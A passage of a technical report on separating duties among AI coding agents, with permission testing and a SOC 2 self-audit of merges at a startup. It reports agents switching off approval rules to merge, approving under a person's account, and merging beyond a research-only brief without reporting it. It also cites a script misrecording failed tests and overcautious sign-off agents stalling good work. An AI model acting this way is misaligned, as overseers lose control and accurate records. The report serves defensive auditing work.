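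At OpenAI, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) had already argued for automated review in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, because people can't thoroughly check the amount of code that AI systems produce. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that a model reviewed all of OpenAI's internal pull requests, and that the reviewer and the code generator were part of the same Codex model. Such a reviewer may well share the generator's blind spots.

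OpenAI also has Auto-review, which *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes as a separate agent that approves or denies actions outside Codex's sandbox, rather than changes to code.

#### Approving and blocking are different powers

When an agent's approval counts toward a merge, the agent can take the place of a person, so its mistakes can let bad code through. An agent that can only block a merge adds a condition for merging, and its mistakes cause delay.

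The evidence on current reviewers supports treating the power to approve differently from the power to veto. In Cuadron and Gupta's tests, the lenient models accepted most wrong programs, so their approval is weak evidence that a program is correct. The strict models rejected so much correct code that giving them a veto would delay a lot of good work unless a person could overrule them.

A sensible starting point is to let the reviewer block merges, let a named person overrule it, and count its approvals only for files where a mistake would be easy to fix. Changes to login code, tests, CI configuration and the reviewer's own instructions should still need a person's approval.

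Some organizations follow standards that limit whose approval can count. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a security framework from the Open Source Security Foundation. Its highest level for source code requires two trusted persons to agree to each change before it enters a protected branch. They can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers.

Two agents with separate accounts therefore don't meet this requirement. If an agent uploads the change under its own identity, two people have to review it.

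## Testing each role before it is used

A merge gate can count approvals correctly and still let one agent push a change through alone, if that agent has powers the team doesn't know about. To find such powers before the pipeline handles real work, the team can record what each agent has once the harness has loaded it, work out what the agent could do with that, and then try the actions that matter.

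*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a practitioner's report of an agent that deleted a production database in nine seconds. The backups were lost too, because the same credentials gave access to both. This is one person's unaudited account, but anyone can check their own system for the same flaw. Jarmak recommends examining what the running process can access, because an architecture diagram may show a separation that the credentials don't enforce.

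### Recording what the harness loaded

The team should start the pipeline exactly as it will run, with the same user account, folder, command-line options and permission mode. It can then make a list for each agent:

| What to record | Where to find it |
|---|---|
| Tools | The tool definitions in the requests that the harness sends to the model |
| Paths | The reads, writes and deletions that succeed when a script tries them inside the agent's sandbox |
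| Network | The connections that succeed from the same place |
| Credentials | The environment variables, key files and stored logins that the agent's shell can read, with the account and permissions behind each |
| Other agents | The tools that start or message agents, and the types of agent they accept |

Several Claude Code commands help with this. According to Anthropic's *debug your config*, `/context` lists the custom subagents and where each definition came from, which reveals whether another file with the same name has replaced the reviewer's definition. `/status` shows which settings sources are active, `/mcp` shows the connected services, and `/hooks` shows the hooks.

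The requests sent to the model are the best record of an agent's tools. Hossain and Mahmud (2026), in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, logged these requests with a proxy and found a fault in their own harness that the transcripts hadn't shown. After the first model call of each turn, the harness put the user's message after the tool calls made in response to it. Asking the agent what it can do is much less reliable. In one of their tests, a model's account of a change was the opposite of what the file showed.

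The tool list applies only to the conditions under which the team made it. Anthropic explains that Claude Code removes some built-in tools from subagents that run in the background, so one definition can produce two different tool lists. Claude Code also detects edits to a definition within a few seconds and applies them the next time it starts that agent, so the team should store a hash of each definition with the list. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) describes an inventory that starts from code and configuration files and then adds what monitoring finds while the agents run.

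Tools from outside services need closer checking. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found mismatches between a tool's description and its code in 10% to 13% of cases. It gives the example of a weather tool that also reads a credentials file and sends out its contents. If the team can't inspect a tool's code, it should record the tool's powers as unknown and assume the worst in the next step.

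### Calculating effective capability

With the lists complete, the team can draw the pipeline as a graph:

1. Draw an arrow from each agent to every power that its tools and credentials give it.
2. Draw an arrow from each agent to every agent it can start, message or reconfigure.
3. Follow the arrows from each agent until they lead nowhere new, and collect the powers along the way.
4. Compare each agent's collection with the table of conflicting duties.

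*Overlaying Governance* (2026) models delegation similarly. It defines the power to act on someone's behalf as the transitive closure of the delegations, or everything reachable by following them to the end.

In an early version of the login pipeline, the developer and the reviewer share a folder and a user account. The developer has editing tools, a shell and a token that can push code. The reviewer has `Read`, `Grep`, `Glob` and `Bash`, and approves changes through its own GitHub connection. The file that defines the reviewer is in the shared folder. The orchestrator has only `Read` and `Agent`.

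| Agent | Powers the team intended | Powers the arrows add |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Edit code, edit tests | Merge, because GitHub's permission to push also allows merging; approve, by rewriting the reviewer's definition |
| Reviewer | Approve | Edit code and tests, through its shell; merge, with the developer's token, which its shell can read |
| Orchestrator | None of these | Edit code, edit tests, approve and merge, through the other two agents |

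All three agents end up with the same four powers. Any one of them could take a change from first edit to merge, so the pipeline fails the rule for k = 2.

Having the repository start the required review removes the most dangerous ways for one agent to gain another's powers, provided that the reviewer runs in a container without the developer's token and that this token can't change workflow files. The developer and orchestrator can then edit and merge, but only the reviewer can approve, so no agent can do all three.

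The developer still has two pairs of permissions that are dangerous together. It can edit code and merge, which is safe only while `main` requires an approval. It can also edit code and existing tests, which is safe only while someone else has to approve changes to those tests. The team should write each of these rules beside the pair it controls, and test both rules.

A route that runs through code is easy to miss. If the approval token is in the reviewer's container, a test file that the developer wrote could use it to approve the change. As in Ellipsis's design, a separate program should post the reviewer's verdict and keep the token outside the container. *AgentLens* (2026) describes an auditing method that looks for such routes by tracing paths from where outside input enters to operations that can do harm.

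Tools can also combine within one agent. In another example from Santra and colleagues, one tool fetches news and leaves its access token in shared memory, and another sends everything in that memory to a preferences server. Neither looks dangerous alone, but together they leak the token. ACaM, their analysis program, finds such combinations in an agent's Python code. It scored an F1 of 98.3% against capabilities that the researchers had labelled by hand in 24 agents. The researchers also ran it on 43 public agents and built working attacks for ten of the flaws it found. It can't inspect remote services, and it marks code it can't resolve as unknown instead of safe.

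*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) proposes that a chain of agents should be able to use only the tools that every agent in it may use, rather than all their tools combined. Under that rule, an orchestrator without editing tools couldn't get code edited by delegating the job. OpenClaw comes close to this by default, since its subagents inherit their parent's restrictions. Unless a test shows that the harness narrows authority in this way, the team should assume that powers add up along the chain.

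### Testing in both directions

Jarmak recommends testing both what each boundary blocks and what it allows. The team first attempts a forbidden action with the agent's ordinary identity, and the enforcing system must refuse it. The team then attempts the permitted action with the identity meant for it. That action must succeed, while closely related destructive actions must still fail. A team that tests only the refusal could mistake an expired credential that blocks everything for a working control, and testing only the permitted action wouldn't show what else the identity can do.

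Here is a set of tests for a reviewer that may read the repository, write to a scratch folder and run tests:

| What the reviewer attempts | Required result | What must enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Change `login.py` from the shell | Refused, and the file's hash is the same | Sandbox |
| Delete `login.py` | Refused, and the file is still there | Sandbox |
| Push a commit to the pull request | Refused, and the head commit is the same | GitHub |
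| Merge a pull request that is ready to merge | Refused, and `main` is the same | GitHub |
| Turn off the approval rule on `main` | Refused, and the rule is still on | GitHub |
| Start or message a developer agent | No such tool is available, and no agent starts | Harness |
| Read the whole diff and run the tests | Succeeds on the head commit | |
| Return its findings | The complete report arrives | |

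The team should run these tests in a practice repository with the same rules as the real one. The merge test needs a pull request that is already approved and has passed its checks. Otherwise GitHub may refuse the merge because those requirements aren't met, and the team won't learn whether the reviewer has permission to merge. The push and merge tests should also use every credential the reviewer's shell can reach, not just the one assigned to the reviewer.

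#### Without the model first

A script can run most of these tests directly, using the reviewer's container and credentials. Each action should first succeed with the protection removed, so that a later refusal can be attributed to the protection. Hossain and Mahmud did this when testing a guard that stops agents from changing the settings that restrict them, such as which folders they may write to. Before calling any model, they confirmed that they could save a change to every protected setting with the guard off.

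The same approach works for a hook. To test its sample database reader, Anthropic suggests asking the agent to run an `UPDATE` statement and checking that the hook blocks it. But one version of that agent also has instructions to refuse write requests, so the model may refuse before the hook runs. The guide contains two versions of the hook's script, and both would pass the `UPDATE` test, although only the longer one blocks `REPLACE` and `MERGE`. Sending sample commands straight to the script is quicker and covers more cases.

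#### Then through the harness

Some live runs are still necessary, because tool lists and hooks take effect only when a model tries to use a tool. A script may work on its own but never run in practice. Anthropic warns that a hook fails silently if its settings misspell the name of the tool it should check.

These runs should use the pipeline's real permission mode. According to Anthropic, the harness in `acceptEdits` mode automatically approves several shell commands in the working directory, including `rm` and `sed`. The `sed` command that weakened the login test could therefore run without a permission prompt in `acceptEdits` mode but trigger one in another mode.

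The team should count how often models attempt a forbidden action, as well as how often they succeed. In Hossain and Mahmud's main tests, models attempted a protected change in 65 of 167 cases and the guard let none through, so the result does test the guard. An earlier test of a different safeguard also produced no harmful actions, but the models hadn't attempted any, so the safeguard was never triggered.

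Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, asked read-only reviewers to write to disposable repositories in five trials per harness. Claude Code had no writing tools, so it couldn't try. Codex tried in all five trials and failed each time. No repository changed, but the Codex log didn't show what had blocked the writes. A team with this result wouldn't know which setting it depends on, so it should turn off one layer at a time in the practice repository until a write succeeds.

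If a model won't attempt a forbidden action, the team can make a test copy of the agent with the same tools, hooks and credentials, but with instructions to attempt it.

#### Whether the role can still do its job

Overly strict limits on an agent don't always produce a clear error. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents under increasingly strict security policies. Most of the failures added by stricter policies were runs that exhausted their budget or finished with a wrong solution. A reviewer that can't run the tests might likewise return a confident report based only on reading the code. The team should give the reviewer a change with a bug that only a test run reveals, and check that the report includes the failing test.

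The program that records the results can also be wrong. Xu and Chen found that an earlier version of their system counted a review as complete when the reviewer had received only 1% of its input. It also accepted a verdict from a reviewer that had crashed. A test run with missing input, an error or no recorded attempt should count as neither a pass nor a failure, and the team should repeat it.

### How many runs are enough

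If ordinary code or a server decides whether to allow an action, one refusal is enough for each route and configuration. If GitHub rejects a push, it will reject the same push again under the same settings. Further testing is more useful on other routes, such as an editing tool, a shell command, a script that the tests start, or a connected service.

Restraint that depends on the model is different, since the same prompt can produce different actions, as it did in Jing's repeated runs. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in a share p of its runs. The chance of seeing no violations in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

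```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n
```

| Clean runs | Highest violation rate they allow, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The shortcut 3/n gives a slightly high bound when there are few runs, so the table uses the exact formula. Sixty clean runs are still compatible with a violation rate of about 5%, and a reviewer with that rate would break the rule about ten times in 200 reviews. One violation in the 60 runs would raise the bound to about 8%.

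The runs also have to be independent and resemble real work. Hossain and Mahmud tested a prompt that named the forbidden settings. It stopped all 36 requests that used those names, but when the user described only a goal, such as reaching the agent from a laptop, models still changed a protected setting in 10 of 36 cases. Each group of 36 came from only six wordings, so Hossain and Mahmud estimate that a group provides closer to six independent runs. With six runs and no violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as 39%.

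Violations can also cluster in particular tasks. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) reports an audit of 110 Codex runs from an experiment that used prompts to ban the agent's file-editing tool. Codex still used the tool to change files 7 times under one version of the ban and 4 times under another, compared with 344 times without a ban. The 4 violations were concentrated in a single task. Sixty repetitions of a different task would probably have missed them, so a team should test with many tasks and wordings.

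Results for one agent don't carry over to another. In *To Run or Not to Run* (2026), prompts told agents not to run tests. Codex almost always obeyed, while Claude Code tried to run tests about 0.8 times per task. OpenCode tried about as often as Claude Code on one set of tasks and never on another.

Enforcing a limit usually takes less work than measuring precisely how reliably an agent keeps to it unenforced. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) compares two similar systems for writing and reviewing code. In one, a limit of 30 iterations appeared only in the prompts, and an agent reached 67. In the other, software enforced the limits, and the agents stayed within them. A team can check an enforced limit with one run that tries to exceed it.

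### When to test again

Jarmak advises repeating the tests after any change to a role, a permission, a delegation path or a tool's interface. For a coding pipeline, this means:

| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The harness version, operating system or permission mode | Everything |
| An agent's tools, definition or outside services | The inventory, the calculation, and the tests for that agent and every agent that can direct it |
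| A token or its permissions | The server tests for every agent that can reach the token |
| The merge rules | The push, approval and merge tests |
| The model or its instructions | The repeated runs that measure restraint |

An update can give an agent a way around a control that the team has tested, even if the control itself doesn't change. Hossain and Mahmud note that their guard covers only the tool for changing settings, so an agent with a shell can get around it by editing the settings file. In the version they measured, an agent that turned on its own shell had to wait for a restart to use it. A later release made newly enabled tools available immediately, so an agent could turn on its shell and bypass the guard in the same session.

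The direct tests are quick, so the pipeline can run them every time it starts and stop if one fails. This also catches changes to a hosted service that happen without a new version number on the team's machines. The longer tests of restraint can wait until the model, instructions or harness changes.

Passing these tests shows that the agent couldn't take the forbidden routes the team tried, in the configuration tested. Other routes may exist, which is why the calculation should come before the tests. The results also don't show whether the reviewer is good at finding bugs, or whether a code comment could persuade it to approve a bad change. The team can test both by giving the reviewer faulty changes, some with comments that argue for approval, and counting how many it approves.

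## Auditing who approved and merged each change

Tests before deployment show what each agent could do with its access, and an audit of the records shows what agents and people did with it. In October 2026, Manji, the technical lead of Bashi AI, audited all 786 pull requests that the company had merged into its own repository in twelve weeks.

Bashi AI builds software that helps credit funds analyse borrowers' confidential financial documents. Prospective clients wanted to know how the company protects those documents, so it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit. In this type of audit, an independent accountant examines a company's controls over its information systems against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA).

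### The control under audit

SOC 2's criterion for changes, CC8.1, is that the company "authorizes, designs, develops or acquires, configures, documents, tests, approves, and implements changes" (quoted in Kirkpatrick, 2019, *SOC 2 Academy*). It doesn't require two people to review each change. Bashi AI chose to offer approval by a non-author as its evidence. Each criterion also has "points of focus", which are detailed suggestions. According to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, a company's controls don't have to address every one, as long as they materially meet the criterion.

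Bashi AI's control was specific enough to check. A change could enter `main`, and a release could enter `production`, only through a pull request that had been approved by someone other than its author and had passed a required check named `test`. Anything that reached `production` went live automatically. The control didn't cover merges between other branches.

The engineering team consisted of Manji, who led it, and two engineers, and all three used Claude Code. Manji ran many sessions in parallel, including the orchestrator and the reviewing session described earlier. None of the agents had its own GitHub account, so each session used the account of the person running it. Manji's account could open, review and merge pull requests and change the branch protection.

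This was a self-audit. Manji directed many of the agents, managed both engineers and chose which incidents to record, and Claude helped analyse the data and draft the paper. No outside auditor has assessed the evidence, and data from one small startup can't establish how common its problems are elsewhere. But the findings are mostly unflattering to the company, and anyone with access to the repository could recompute the main counts from GitHub's records. The findings about what agents did depend on private transcripts, which Manji can't release.

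### Checking one merge

Manji's check takes each merged pull request and asks whether it had an approval and a test result for the exact code that went in:

1. Find the pull request's head commit at the time of the merge. If GitHub squashed the commits into one, the new commit on `main` is the wrong one to look up.
2. Look for an approval of the head commit that an account other than the author's submitted before the merge. It must be that reviewer's latest review before the merge, and nobody may have dismissed it.
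3. Collect the runs of the required check on the same commit that started before the merge, and take the one that started last.
4. Confirm that this run succeeded and finished before the merge.

Suppose the reviewer approves commit A of the login change at 10:00, and the developer pushes commit B at 10:05. The tests on B start at 10:06 and pass at 10:12, but someone merges the pull request at 10:10. This merge fails both the approval check and the test check, because the reviewer approved only commit A and the tests on B were still running. Anyone who looked quickly at the pull request the next day would see an approval and passing tests.

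If a team writes its own version, a rerun can hide an earlier failed check, because GitHub's API returns only the latest attempt unless the program requests all of them. The pseudocode in Manji's paper also omits a condition given in the text, that an approval must be the reviewer's latest review. A program that follows only the pseudocode could count an approval that the reviewer later replaced with an objection.

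On a protected branch, GitHub should already enforce these conditions. The check doesn't rely on that enforcement, so it also finds merges made while protection was off or into a branch that never had any. It needed about a thousand read-only requests for the 786 pull requests, few enough to run the check on a schedule.

Like GitHub's ban on self-approval, the check misses an approver who pushed some of the code but didn't open the pull request. Manji reports that the lead account had made the last push, a branch update, on some of the pull requests it approved.

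### Results by period

A bot that updates software packages opened 63 of the pull requests, and Manji reports those separately. The other 723 fall into three periods:

| Period | Merges | Head commit approved before merge | Tests passed on head commit before merge | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 |
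| Enforced, from 3 October, all branches | 273 | 267 | 267 | 267 |
| Enforced, `main` only | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 |

During setup, most merges had passing tests but no approval, because administrators could merge without one. For 264 merges, nobody but the author had approved any version beforehand, and for another 22, the approval was for an earlier commit. These merges predate the control, so Manji doesn't count them as violations.

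In the transition period, the team worked under the rule but suspended it for individual merges, mostly during a security clean-up. Of the 18 merges that failed the check, 17 went into `main` or `production` and violated the control. Thirteen of those received approval afterwards and four never did. The other merge went into a working branch, which the control didn't cover.

Every merge into `main` from 3 October onward passed. The enforced period lasted only two weeks, but the gate worked as the team had configured it throughout.

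### What the perfect score leaves out

The check confirms that a second account approved the code. Manji used the session transcripts to find out who or what had been using that account:

| Valid approval came from | Pull request came from | Merges into `main` |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's account | The lead account | 185 |
| An engineer's account | The other engineer's account | 7 |
| Only the lead account, through an agent | An engineer's account, with signs of agent work | 57 |
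| Only the lead account, through an agent | An engineer's account, without such signs | 14 |

Of the 263 merges, 71 (27%) relied entirely on an approval that an agent had submitted as the technical lead. Usually, an agent session reviewed an engineer's pull request, confirmed that the tests had passed on the head commit and submitted the approval, which GitHub recorded as an ordinary approval by the lead.

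Manji made the decision behind some of these approvals and left others to a session instructed to review the change critically. Manji kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now establish who decided any of the 71. In 57 of them an agent had also worked on the change, and the records don't show whether a person read it or agents wrote and approved it on their own.

The evidence that agents submitted the approvals is fairly strong. From 28 September, the lead account approved 86 pull requests from colleagues, and Manji traced the approval of each to an agent's command. The account also made 317 merges in that period, and the transcripts link 310 of them to an agent's command, an agent's script or an automatic merge that an agent had set up. A manual check of 15 matched approvals and 15 matched merges found one error.

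The other 192 merges aren't confirmed human decisions either. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines, and one engineer reported using review agents.

Counting only labelled agent work would have missed most of this activity. Manji classified 657 of the 786 pull requests as agent-associated, but only 229 carried a marker, such as a line naming an agent as co-author. The other 428 had no marker and came from the lead account. Where transcripts existed, they confirmed that an agent had opened 330 of 342. Some teams remove markers on purpose. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026), a study of instruction files for coding agents, found files with instructions for agents to hide their involvement, including one that bans AI attribution in commits, pull requests "or anywhere else".

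### How merges got past the gate

#### Agents switched the rule off

On 25 September, an agent session extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later, another session lifted it. That session and its workers then merged nine pull requests as administrators before restoring the rule at 16:19. None of the ten pull requests the team merged that day had an approval.

The later suspensions were shorter. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. From 30 September, under a recorded emergency change, scripts turned off enforcement for administrators before each merge and turned it back on immediately afterwards.

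An auditor who checked the settings on any of those evenings would have found the rule in force. GitHub's settings page shows only the current state, and Bashi AI's plan didn't include programmatic access to the organization's audit log, so Manji had to reconstruct the history from the company's change log and the transcripts. Agent sessions had issued every protection change in the transcripts, though a change made through the website wouldn't appear there.

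The credential that let an agent approve a change could therefore also suspend the approval rule. A designer should remove this combination of powers first, because it makes every other rule on the branch optional.

#### A script recorded failed tests as passing

On 1 October, while the rule was off, the merge script was the only remaining safeguard. After someone or something reran a failed job, the script read the pull request's combined status instead of the result of the required check on the head commit. It therefore treated the tests as passed and merged four pull requests. Three had a completed, failed run, and the fourth had no run that started before the merge.

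Agents helped write the change log, so it repeated the script's mistake and recorded all four as passing. For the study, Manji used the log only for dates and causes, and checked every merge against GitHub's records. The script now reads the named check on the head commit.

The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on `main` that day, so the four changes may have been harmless. But an equally bad misreading could have let a serious bug through.

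#### Seven pull requests merged in 58 seconds

By 14 October, agents had built a redesign of the website as a stack of eight pull requests, each merging into the branch of the one below it. Only the bottom one would merge into `main`. An engineer approved all eight within ten minutes, with a written review of each.

The orchestrator then merged the upper seven pull requests from the top down with a single command. Each merge added a commit to the pull request below, so when that one was merged in turn, its approval was for an older commit and the tests hadn't run on the new one. Six of the seven merges therefore failed Manji's check. Their tests started about 8 to 11 minutes later and all passed.

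These merges didn't break any rules, because they went into working branches. The combined change of 1,325 lines then went through the gate properly. GitHub dismissed the old approval of the bottom pull request, the engineer approved the new version, and the tests passed before the merge.

Checking only the combined change is a reasonable design, but it leaves a confusing history. In the records, seven merges appear under the technical lead's name, six of them with outdated approvals. A reader also can't tell from the records whether the engineer reread the whole change at the end or relied on the eight earlier reviews.

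Outdated approvals were also common on protected branches, but GitHub dismissed them when the head commit changed. From 28 September, it dismissed 106 approvals on 84 pull requests, and 83 of those pull requests received a new approval before merging. Dismissed approvals stay in the history, so anyone counting approvals from an export has to exclude them. GitHub doesn't mark outdated approvals on unprotected branches, so the auditor has to compare the approved commit with the one that was merged.

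#### A research agent merged code

On 19 August, a worker with a research-only brief merged two pull requests. Its report didn't mention the merges, and the team found out about them from a routine query. Separate working directories now keep sessions from changing each other's branches, but a session with the lead's credential can still merge any approved pull request, even if its brief doesn't allow merging.

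Between 21 September and 8 October, Manji wrote 45 standing corrections to agents' behavior, in files that later sessions were supposed to read. Mechanisms fully enforced only 3 of them and partly enforced another 7. The remaining 35 were instructions alone. A model helped with this classification and no second person checked it, so the split is approximate, but the team was clearly writing rules much faster than it was enforcing them.

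### The same gap in public repositories

Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, ran into the same problem with public data. They studied 29,585 pull requests, most from mid-2025, involving five coding tools, and classified each by who started it and who merged it. Agents started at least 96% of the pull requests for Cursor, Devin and Copilot, but nearly all the merges came from people's accounts.

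Accounts that Chung and Hassan classified as agents merged only 54 pull requests, 0.24% of those merged. In 33 of these, a person had reviewed the change first, so the bot probably carried out that person's decision. The other 21 had no recorded review. Someone might have told GitHub to merge automatically once the tests passed, an administrator might have waived the review requirement, or an agent might have decided alone. The event history looks the same in each case, so telling them apart would require the repository's protection settings, which GitHub shows only to administrators.

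The real number of merges that agents decided by themselves could be higher than the 21 cases Chung and Hassan treat as an upper limit. They identified agents by GitHub's bot label and by names such as "copilot" or "devin" in the login, so they would count an agent that used an ordinary personal account as a person. In the Bashi AI study, this method would have classified the lead account's 317 merges as human. Their finding that people keep almost all merge authority is therefore reliable only as a claim about which accounts merged changes, not about who was using those accounts.

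The record of a review also gives little information about the review's quality. Chung and Hassan point out that a thirty-second approval and a careful reading create the same event in the history.

### What the reviewers did

Manji asked the two engineers about their approvals, using a scale of 1 to 5. They gave ratings of 3 and 4 for having read and understood every changed line, and 2 and 3 for knowing who had prepared a change opened from someone else's account. The true ratings could be lower, because the engineers were answering their manager and could hardly be anonymous.

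The engineer who used review agents had them read the change line by line and run the tests, then checked their findings and decided whether to approve. GitHub records this approval the same way as one from a person who reviewed the change alone. Manji suggests that a team write down what its approvals mean. This engineer's approval meant that a person had validated the agents' findings and accepted the change, which is less than many auditors would assume.

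Both engineers said review helped most when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as boundary values or real data. In one case, the automated tests had passed, but a test failed in three of five runs on the engineer's machine. The agent's code was fixed before the merge.

In another case, an engineer approved two pull requests on condition that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it counted both as ordinary approvals, and the lead account merged the pull requests without the fix. A reviewer with a condition should request changes and approve only after the condition is met.

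It is hard to tell from the records whether the engineers had enough time. From 28 September, they gave 259 of the 360 approvals that remained valid, with a median of 6.5 per day on days when an engineer approved anything. The median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1.0 to 21.7 hours. But in those weeks the team also changed its tests, began merging changes one at a time and cleared a large backlog, so Manji doesn't attribute the delay to the approval rule.

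### What the records can tell an auditor

Manji's comparison of auditors' likely questions with GitHub's records can be condensed as follows:

| Auditor's question | What GitHub's records answer | What they leave open | What to record as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approved the change? | Which account, and when | Whether a person or an agent decided | The session that submitted the approval, and whose decision it carried |
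| Was the approved version merged? | Whether the approval names the head commit | How closely anyone read a change that combines several others | The target branch of every merge, and the approval of the final combination |
| Did the tests pass first? | The result and times of each run | Which tests the check contained that day | The check's list of jobs, with dates |
| Did anything bypass the process? | The current protection settings | Earlier settings, and merges into unprotected branches | Every change to the settings, with its author, time and reason |
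| Who merged it? | Which account, and when | Whether an agent or script acted, and on whose instruction | The session or script, and the instruction |

Judging by the middle columns, GitHub is good evidence about accounts, commits and times. But it has no field for the decision to accept a change, which separation of duties is supposed to assign to a second party.

A note of "approved by the lead" in an agent's review doesn't prove that the lead approved the change, because the agent could write that whether or not it was true. A session identifier has the same weakness unless the system ties it to an identity that the agent can't change.

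It also helps to record what the person approving the change was deciding. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper on the ethics of coding agents, argues that approving a pull request is not the same as controlling it. It recommends that the description list every choice the task left open. For the login change, that would include whether differently capitalized addresses share one failure count. Nobody has tested the recommendation with software teams, but such a list would give an auditor something more specific to examine than the approval alone.

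#### Logs that GitHub already provides

GitHub records some of the missing information for its own agent. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, log entries record whether the actor was an agent, which session produced the event and which person initiated it. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) says that each commit by the Copilot coding agent lists Copilot as author and the person who assigned the task as co-author, and links to the session's logs.

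These features wouldn't have solved Bashi AI's problem. Only owners of enterprise accounts can see the audit entries, which they find by filtering for Copilot as the actor. A Claude Code session that uses a person's login would presumably appear as that person. Auditors also need to know how each tool assigns authorship, since *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) found that some providers attribute agent work to the agent and others attribute the same kind of work to the user.

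Claude Code deletes its transcripts after about 30 days, so Manji couldn't trace commands that agents ran before 14 September. GitHub shows agent events from the past 180 days. A team that expects a full-year audit should copy both records to storage that the agents can't alter.

GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes how to send Copilot prompts, responses and tool calls to an outside log system as they occur. GitHub shortens any record over 1 MB and marks it as truncated, so the log may not contain the whole exchange.

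#### What a SOC 2 auditor would probably examine

Manji expects an auditor to start with the five releases into `production` and the changes they contained. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 merges with agent-submitted approvals had reached production. An auditor would probably assume the technical lead had personally submitted those approvals, so the company plans to disclose the practice in its system description, which accompanies a SOC 2 report and describes the company's systems and controls.

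This sample would exclude the six outdated approvals in the stack. It would include the transition-period merges if their code had been released, but CC8.1 allows for emergency changes. Manji expects an approval given after the merge, under a recorded emergency procedure, to count as a different finding from no approval at all.

The SOC 2 criteria may soon change. The AICPA is taking comments on a revision until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). It is also revising the criteria for system descriptions (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). The accounting firm KPMG expects the new criteria to address AI and lists development among the uses of AI that may matter to an examination (*The future of SOC reporting*). A company preparing now should ask its auditor which version will apply.

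### Manji's checklist

Manji ends with eight recommendations for teams whose agents work through GitHub or a similar service:

1. Give each agent role its own identity, require approval from a code owner who is a person, and let only people change the protection settings.
2. Require someone other than the last person or agent to push to approve the latest changes.
3. Put the session identifier in every review and merge message.
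4. Decide which branches the gate covers, and protect working branches too if merges into them must carry evidence.
5. Make merge scripts read the required check on the head commit, never a combined status.
6. Run the merge check on a schedule and report the results for each branch separately.
7. Log every change to the protection settings, and keep a history of what the required check contains.
8. Ask reviewers from time to time what they read and what they rely on.

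Only the fifth was in place during the study, and Manji had run the merge check just once. The rest are proposals that Bashi AI hasn't tested. If a team can't adopt them all at once, the first and seventh deserve priority. With separate identities, an auditor could have seen which approvals came from agents, and with a log of protection changes, they could have found the ten-second suspension without searching thousands of transcript files.

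Three days after the study ended, agents at Bashi AI were still using the lead's account, and the working branches were still unprotected. Manji planned to put the first four items in place before the auditor tested the company's controls.

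## What separation costs and whether the code is better

Separating duties can slow a team because changes must wait for a second party. It can also cost money, since every extra agent must read the code. It can block good work too, as when Jing's deployed system refused some ordinary tasks.

Separate credentials take effort to set up but add little overhead per change, whereas an extra agent uses tokens every time it runs. Most experiments measure whether extra agents produce better code, not whether separate credentials prevent abuse, so a poor result for a team of agents is no reason to let a developer agent approve its own work.

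### SWE-Team-Bench

Wang, Yuan and Jiang (2026), in *SWE-Team-Bench*, tested a full division of duties. They turned 246 real GitHub issues from SWE-bench, a standard coding benchmark, into 250 scenarios. In each, four or five agents running on the same model act for different people in a software company:

- The implementer is the only agent that can edit the code.
- The reviewer can request changes or approve.
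- The code owner gives an approval that must name the files it covers.
- The CI owner records test runs and is the only agent that can submit the patch.
- In 150 scenarios, a fifth agent responsible for quality assurance (QA), security or releases must sign off before the code owner does.

Each agent has different tools and its own private evidence, such as steps for reproducing the bug or a record of outdated approvals. A scenario has 18 private files on average.

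Every run gets three separate scores. The patch is correct if it passes SWE-bench's official tests. The workflow is complete if the right agents read their evidence, gave their approvals and recorded the tests. The constraints are met if the patch changes every required file and no forbidden files, and the code owner's approval covers the required files.

| Model | Correct patch | Completed workflow | Respected constraints | Correct patches among completed workflows |
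|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 35.2% | 78.4% | 98.8% | 36.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.8% | 47.2% | 90.8% | 27.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13.6% | 53.2% | 86.4% | 18.8% |

Even with the best team, nearly two thirds of the patches that received every approval were wrong. Across the three models, 45 correct patches came from runs that did not complete the workflow.

This is partly due to the benchmark's test tool. When the CI owner runs the tests, the tool records a run but doesn't execute the project's test suite, so agents approve patches mostly by reading the code. A server that ran the tests could have stopped some of the bad patches. The result is therefore stronger evidence about the risk of approving without tests than about a complete merge gate.

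#### Waiting or shipping without sign-off

The QA, security and release owners often lacked the evidence they needed to sign off, and the teams responded in two ways.

With Claude Opus 5.5, these owners withheld their sign-off in 120 of 150 runs. In 114 of those, the team waited until it ran out of turns. The limit was over 90 turns, while completed workflows took a median of 13. Twenty of the Opus runs that hit the limit already contained a correct patch.

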